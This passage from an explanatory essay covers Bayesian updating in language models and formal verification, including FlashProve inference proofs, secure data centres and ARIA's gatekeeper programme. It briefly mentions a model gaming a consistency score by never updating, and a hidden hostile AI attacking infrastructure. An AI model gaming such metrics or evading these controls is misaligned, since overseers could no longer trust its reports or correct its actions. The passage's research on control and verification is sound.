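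Filbry and colleagues tested a case where the model supplies the likelihoods. In a game of twenty questions about animals, they compared a model's credences with those that follow from its own judgements of how well each answer fits each animal. Reasoning helped all three models here too, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Why larger models do better and still fail

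Imran and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent with Bayes' rule. Later studies found widespread violations, but the results don't conflict because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Reasoning or tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Six, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 | Later predictions with earlier ones | No | Drift, especially over long continuations |
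| Imran and colleagues | Base models up to 14.8 billion parameters | Updates with the model's own likelihoods | No | Correlation rises with size; updates too small |
| He and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 | Changes in credence with starting credence | Written reasoning | Beliefs usually move further in the direction they already lean |
| Samanta and colleagues | Seven, with 3 to 70 billion parameters | Predictions with the exact posterior | No | Better inference with size, but larger models overshoot |
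| Filbry and colleagues | Recent open models and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated posterior with the exact one | Both with and without | Poor without reasoning; near exact with it, or with code on hard problems |

"More consistent" only compares models with each other, and a correlation that rises from 0.48 to 0.74 still allows many violations. Larger models also seem to make larger updates. Imran and colleagues found that slopes mostly rose towards 1 as models got larger, and Samanta and colleagues found that small models updated too little and large ones too much. A larger model could therefore be better at updating in the right direction but still update by the wrong amount.

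The amount of calculation a model can do before answering seems to matter more than its size. A model that must state a posterior immediately has to do several multiplications and a division within its fixed number of layers. Written reasoning lets it store intermediate results. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also found that extended reasoning greatly improved inference but only modestly improved the choice of what evidence to gather.

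He and colleagues' findings on reasoning seem to contradict this, but their questions did not supply likelihoods. In ProteinWorld, the prompt gives all the inputs, and the model reasons by calculating with them. In a debate about values, a model has to judge how strong each argument is, and it can overrate the ones that support its first answer. Reasoning can correct the arithmetic without improving that judgement. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer calculation errors. The studies give less reason to expect that those models judge the strength of evidence better.

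### Training for consistency

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, leaving its earlier answers in view. These answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the model's probabilities should not change on average. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently drawn answers ("seeds") in the prompt reduced the drift.

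They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B so that their early probabilities matched the later, stable ones. This greatly reduced the drift, including on benchmarks not used for training. With five seeds, the tuned Llama model was about as accurate as the original answering once. Its expected calibration error was lower, at 0.067 instead of 0.107 on one set of commonsense questions.

However, consistency and calibration did not always improve together. On the same questions, the untuned model's calibration error rose from 0.127 with no seeds to 0.152 with one and 0.197 with five, even though seeds reduce drift. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary but does not ensure calibration, and that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

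This training doesn't teach a model to learn from evidence, because the training sequences contain none. A model that ignored everything after the question would meet the training target. He et al. suggest training on the Martingale Score, but a model could also bring that score to zero by never updating its beliefs. They propose also checking whether accuracy improves. Testing the model on problems with known likelihoods would be a further safeguard, because ignoring the evidence in those problems gives the wrong posterior.

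Another approach is to train a language model on the answers of an assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user, sees which one the user prefers, and tries again. The Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 81% of the time after the final round, while ordinary language models did considerably worse.

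*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training changes inside a model by comparing two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. The assistant's mistakes are useful for training because they reflect what the evidence supported at the time, while a user's true preference may have been impossible to infer from that evidence.

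The researchers asked whether each model acts like the Bayesian assistant, encodes the right credences, uses them, and turns them into a choice correctly.

- Acting: on new cases, the Bayesian-trained model agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the other model 69%. Chance would give 33%.
- Encoding: probes recovered the assistant's credences from both models' middle layers, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one.
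- Using: the researchers replaced part of the activations with a pattern representing a different belief about the user. The Bayesian-trained model then gave the recommendation the new belief implied in 77% of cases, weighting equally those where it should and should not have changed. The other model scored 52%, close to chance.
- Choosing: an exact formula applied to the Bayesian-trained model's decoded credences agreed with the assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model itself. For the other model the formula reached 78%, so that model encoded information it did not fully use.

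These results are better evidence of learned updating than a consistency score, because when the researchers changed the model's belief, its recommendation often changed with it. But the effect was incomplete and appeared only when they altered many tokens and several layers at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They tested the same kind of task the model had trained on, so the study doesn't show that the model would update better on other tasks, such as medical diagnosis.

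Greater consistency can also make a model less accurate. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several methods for getting language models to incorporate evidence. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, but the non-Bayesian methods often did better on the final task. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately.

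For example, suppose a model assigns a positive test a probability of 0.9 in sick patients and 0.1 in healthy ones, when the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4. If the prior probability of sickness is 0.5, then after a positive test Bayes' rule gives 0.9 with the model's figures and 0.6 with the true ones. A model that moved only to 0.7 would violate Bayes' rule but be closer to the correct answer. Training it to follow its own likelihoods exactly would make its answers worse until someone corrected the likelihoods.

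### One violation against many passes

The claim that a model updates by Bayes' rule covers every prior, every piece of evidence and every way of wording them. It is therefore a Π1 statement, as defined earlier, so one clear violation refutes it but no number of passed tests proves it. Gemma 4's answer of 0.643 instead of 0.967 refutes the claim for that model when run without reasoning, because the prompt stated everything the calculation needed. A violation on an open-ended question is less conclusive, since the tester may have measured the wrong credence or misjudged what the model took the evidence to mean. The claim also needs a tolerance, because rounding alone would violate exact equality.

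If 40 independent runs all stayed within the tolerance, that would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7% on problems drawn the same way as the test problems.

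## Verification in practice: cost, scale and expert judgement

Until recently, proving anything substantial about real software took experts years. AI systems now write such proofs in days, so deciding what to prove is increasingly the hard part.

### Proofs written by AI

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into exact specifications and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The property proved is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed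 internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives about 600,000 lines for a typical one. For comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark for proof assistants, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so a test that tries many small inputs is unlikely to trigger it. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed programs.

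The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor with inputs under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of Linux. They rule out only crashes and similar failures, so an image library that turned every photograph into a grey square could satisfy the specification as long as it exited normally. They have no bearing on whether an AI model's credences are sensible.

The project was also easier because "does not crash" means much the same thing for every program, and the OSS-Fuzz developers had already written tests that Claude could convert. Nobody has a similar set of tests for correct updating, because each test would need a prior and a likelihood that people accept as right.

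The cost of formalising mathematics has fallen in the same way. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, built the platform on which Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable public model, though Anthropic's own costs may have been different. The mathematician mentioned in the title had received £1 million for a five-year project to formalise the same theorem.

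People can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines because Lean checked the proof, and the comparator tool described earlier confirmed that the theorem's statement matches Mathlib's. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community also used con-leche and con-ron, two checkers formally proved to never accept an incorrect proof. According to Mint, the checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. These precautions deal with faults in a proof or its checker. They work so well for famous theorems partly because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means.

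Software adds a further gap between the program and the mathematical description used in the proof. Category Labs, a blockchain company, proved in Rocq that any transaction its system accepts can pay at least its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less useful for this work. It covers a model of the design, so the theorem would still hold if a programmer implemented the design incorrectly. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving facts about the compiled machine instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate their result either.

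### Whether the model ran as written

Engineers can verify a lot of what surrounds a trained network without knowing what the network has learned. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre that could protect a model's weights even from the most advanced state attackers. It would have strictly separated parts, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols for communication between the parts.

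The first verified pieces of such a system may be small. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a related attempt, linked to RAND, to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. These lines carry out the WireGuard handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection between two computers. The goal is to prove that the code is memory safe and follows the protocol. If the attempt fails, the team plans to document where the tools or the AI fell short.

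FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Without such a proof, customers can't tell whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model, and outside evaluators can't tell whether the public is getting the model they tested.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each reply can then come with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a client can check it in about 17 seconds. The overhead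 is about 72-fold per GPU compared with ordinary serving software.

Proving that every reply came from the agreed model is too expensive, but a customer could ask for proofs of a random sample after receiving the replies. If a provider used a different model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one reply from that model, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it.

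FlashProve has a trusted base too. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a dishonest provider can't get a false claim accepted. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and Anthropic does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Such a proof, combined with a commitment to the weights that the evaluators tested, would let users confirm that they were getting the version to which a statistical guarantee of calibration applies. They would still have to judge whether their own questions resembled the test cases.

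A proof in the style of FlashProve could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Gemma 4's weights had produced its wrong answer to the protein puzzle. The credence would still be wrong, because the weights do not compute Bayes' rule in that case. Showing that a model updates correctly would require a proof about what its weights compute. The network verifiers discussed earlier produce such proofs, but only for much smaller networks and simpler properties.

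### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent public attempt to go further is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, much as in the guaranteed safe AI framework. Its political aim was to use this demonstration to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifiable check on what the AI does.

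In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme was designed partly to show that gatekeepers work. It has stopped trying to make them a condition for deploying powerful AI, although neither reason is a finding that they can't work.

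The new tools are for large groups of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs together. Ammann puts particular weight on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose a neural network keeps a generator close to its target speed. If the current deviation is $x$, each correction leaves a deviation between $0.4x$ and $0.6x$. A suitable certificate is the function

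$$V(x)=x^2$$

which falls to at most 36% of its previous value at every step. The deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, and after ten steps it is at most 0.6% of what it was. The checker has to confirm only that a single step always reduces $V$, which requires a bound on the network's corrections but no understanding of how the network chooses them.

The certificate also depends on a model of the generator. If something the model leaves out pushes the speed up by one unit at every step, the deviation can settle at as much as 2.5 units, even though the proof is correct. Ammann's plans include monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs. A monitor could raise an alarm when the deviation stops shrinking, which offers some protection against misspecification, but only after the error has begun to show.

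As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Some of the programme's research therefore aims to help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions. The programme also studies how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification, such as a limit on how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

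### Where specifications come from

Even before AI made proofs easy to produce, people disagreed about whether anyone could write the necessary specifications. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and data that nobody has. In Dickson's view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive how an AI system's actions will affect people.

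Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but reached a different conclusion. He argued that engineers can design systems to be provable, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. This is also the usual reply to arguments from the halting problem. Engineering fields already have formal models and design rules, and the fundamental laws of physics that govern everyday life are known. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof that it meets a specification, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design.

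Critics answered that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to build a usable model. Engineers make different simplifying assumptions for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they often rely on measurements instead of deriving results from deeper theory. One critic doubted that somebody who knew only quantum field theory could predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure. Another participant replied that physicists know how the deeper theories lead to the simpler ones, and why they can ignore what each step leaves out.

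A more important objection than the physics concerns harm to things outside the system. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because both motors are part of the system being modelled. But to prove that the program's ordinary network traffic will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the specification would have to describe every database the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. The objection is stronger for a proof that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless, because biologists understand cells much less completely than programmers understand databases.

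Omohundro's goals were narrower than some critics had assumed. When one asked about proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said the aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. That means software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and eventually provable controls on the computers that run AI. The critic accepted this as a useful supplement to alignment but pointed out that an AI might act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that a hidden, hostile AI could be a very serious problem.

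Omohundro's argument is strongest for parts that people design, such as Carey's shutdown module or a short program that applies Bayes' rule. It is much weaker for a language model's credences, which come from training, and for calibration, which depends on the outside world. Even for ordinary software, Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

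### What "formally verified" means

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which object they have proved, and what the proof assumes. A company that proved only that its model's probabilities sum to 1 could truthfully call the model formally verified, and customers might assume that it was also calibrated.

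Keles's argument is partly about reputation. When verifying a compiler took years, outsiders could reasonably assume that the researchers had not spent that time on a trivial property. Other experts reviewed the work, built on it and still found bugs. AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software far faster than experts can review it, so the label now carries less information.

Keles also observes that people can often check a test more easily than a proof. A person can reproduce the one failure described in a bug report, but a proof covers every case, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker may undermine all of it. Proving facts about compiled programs, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the need to trust the programming language and its compiler, but not the models of the processor and Linux.

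Keles expects verification to work best for components such as databases, which have clear mathematical descriptions, and worst for the parts closest to users, where correctness depends partly on taste and on what people want. By that standard, a program that computes a posterior from a stated prior should be much easier to verify than an assistant that has to judge how much a vague remark in a conversation should change its beliefs.
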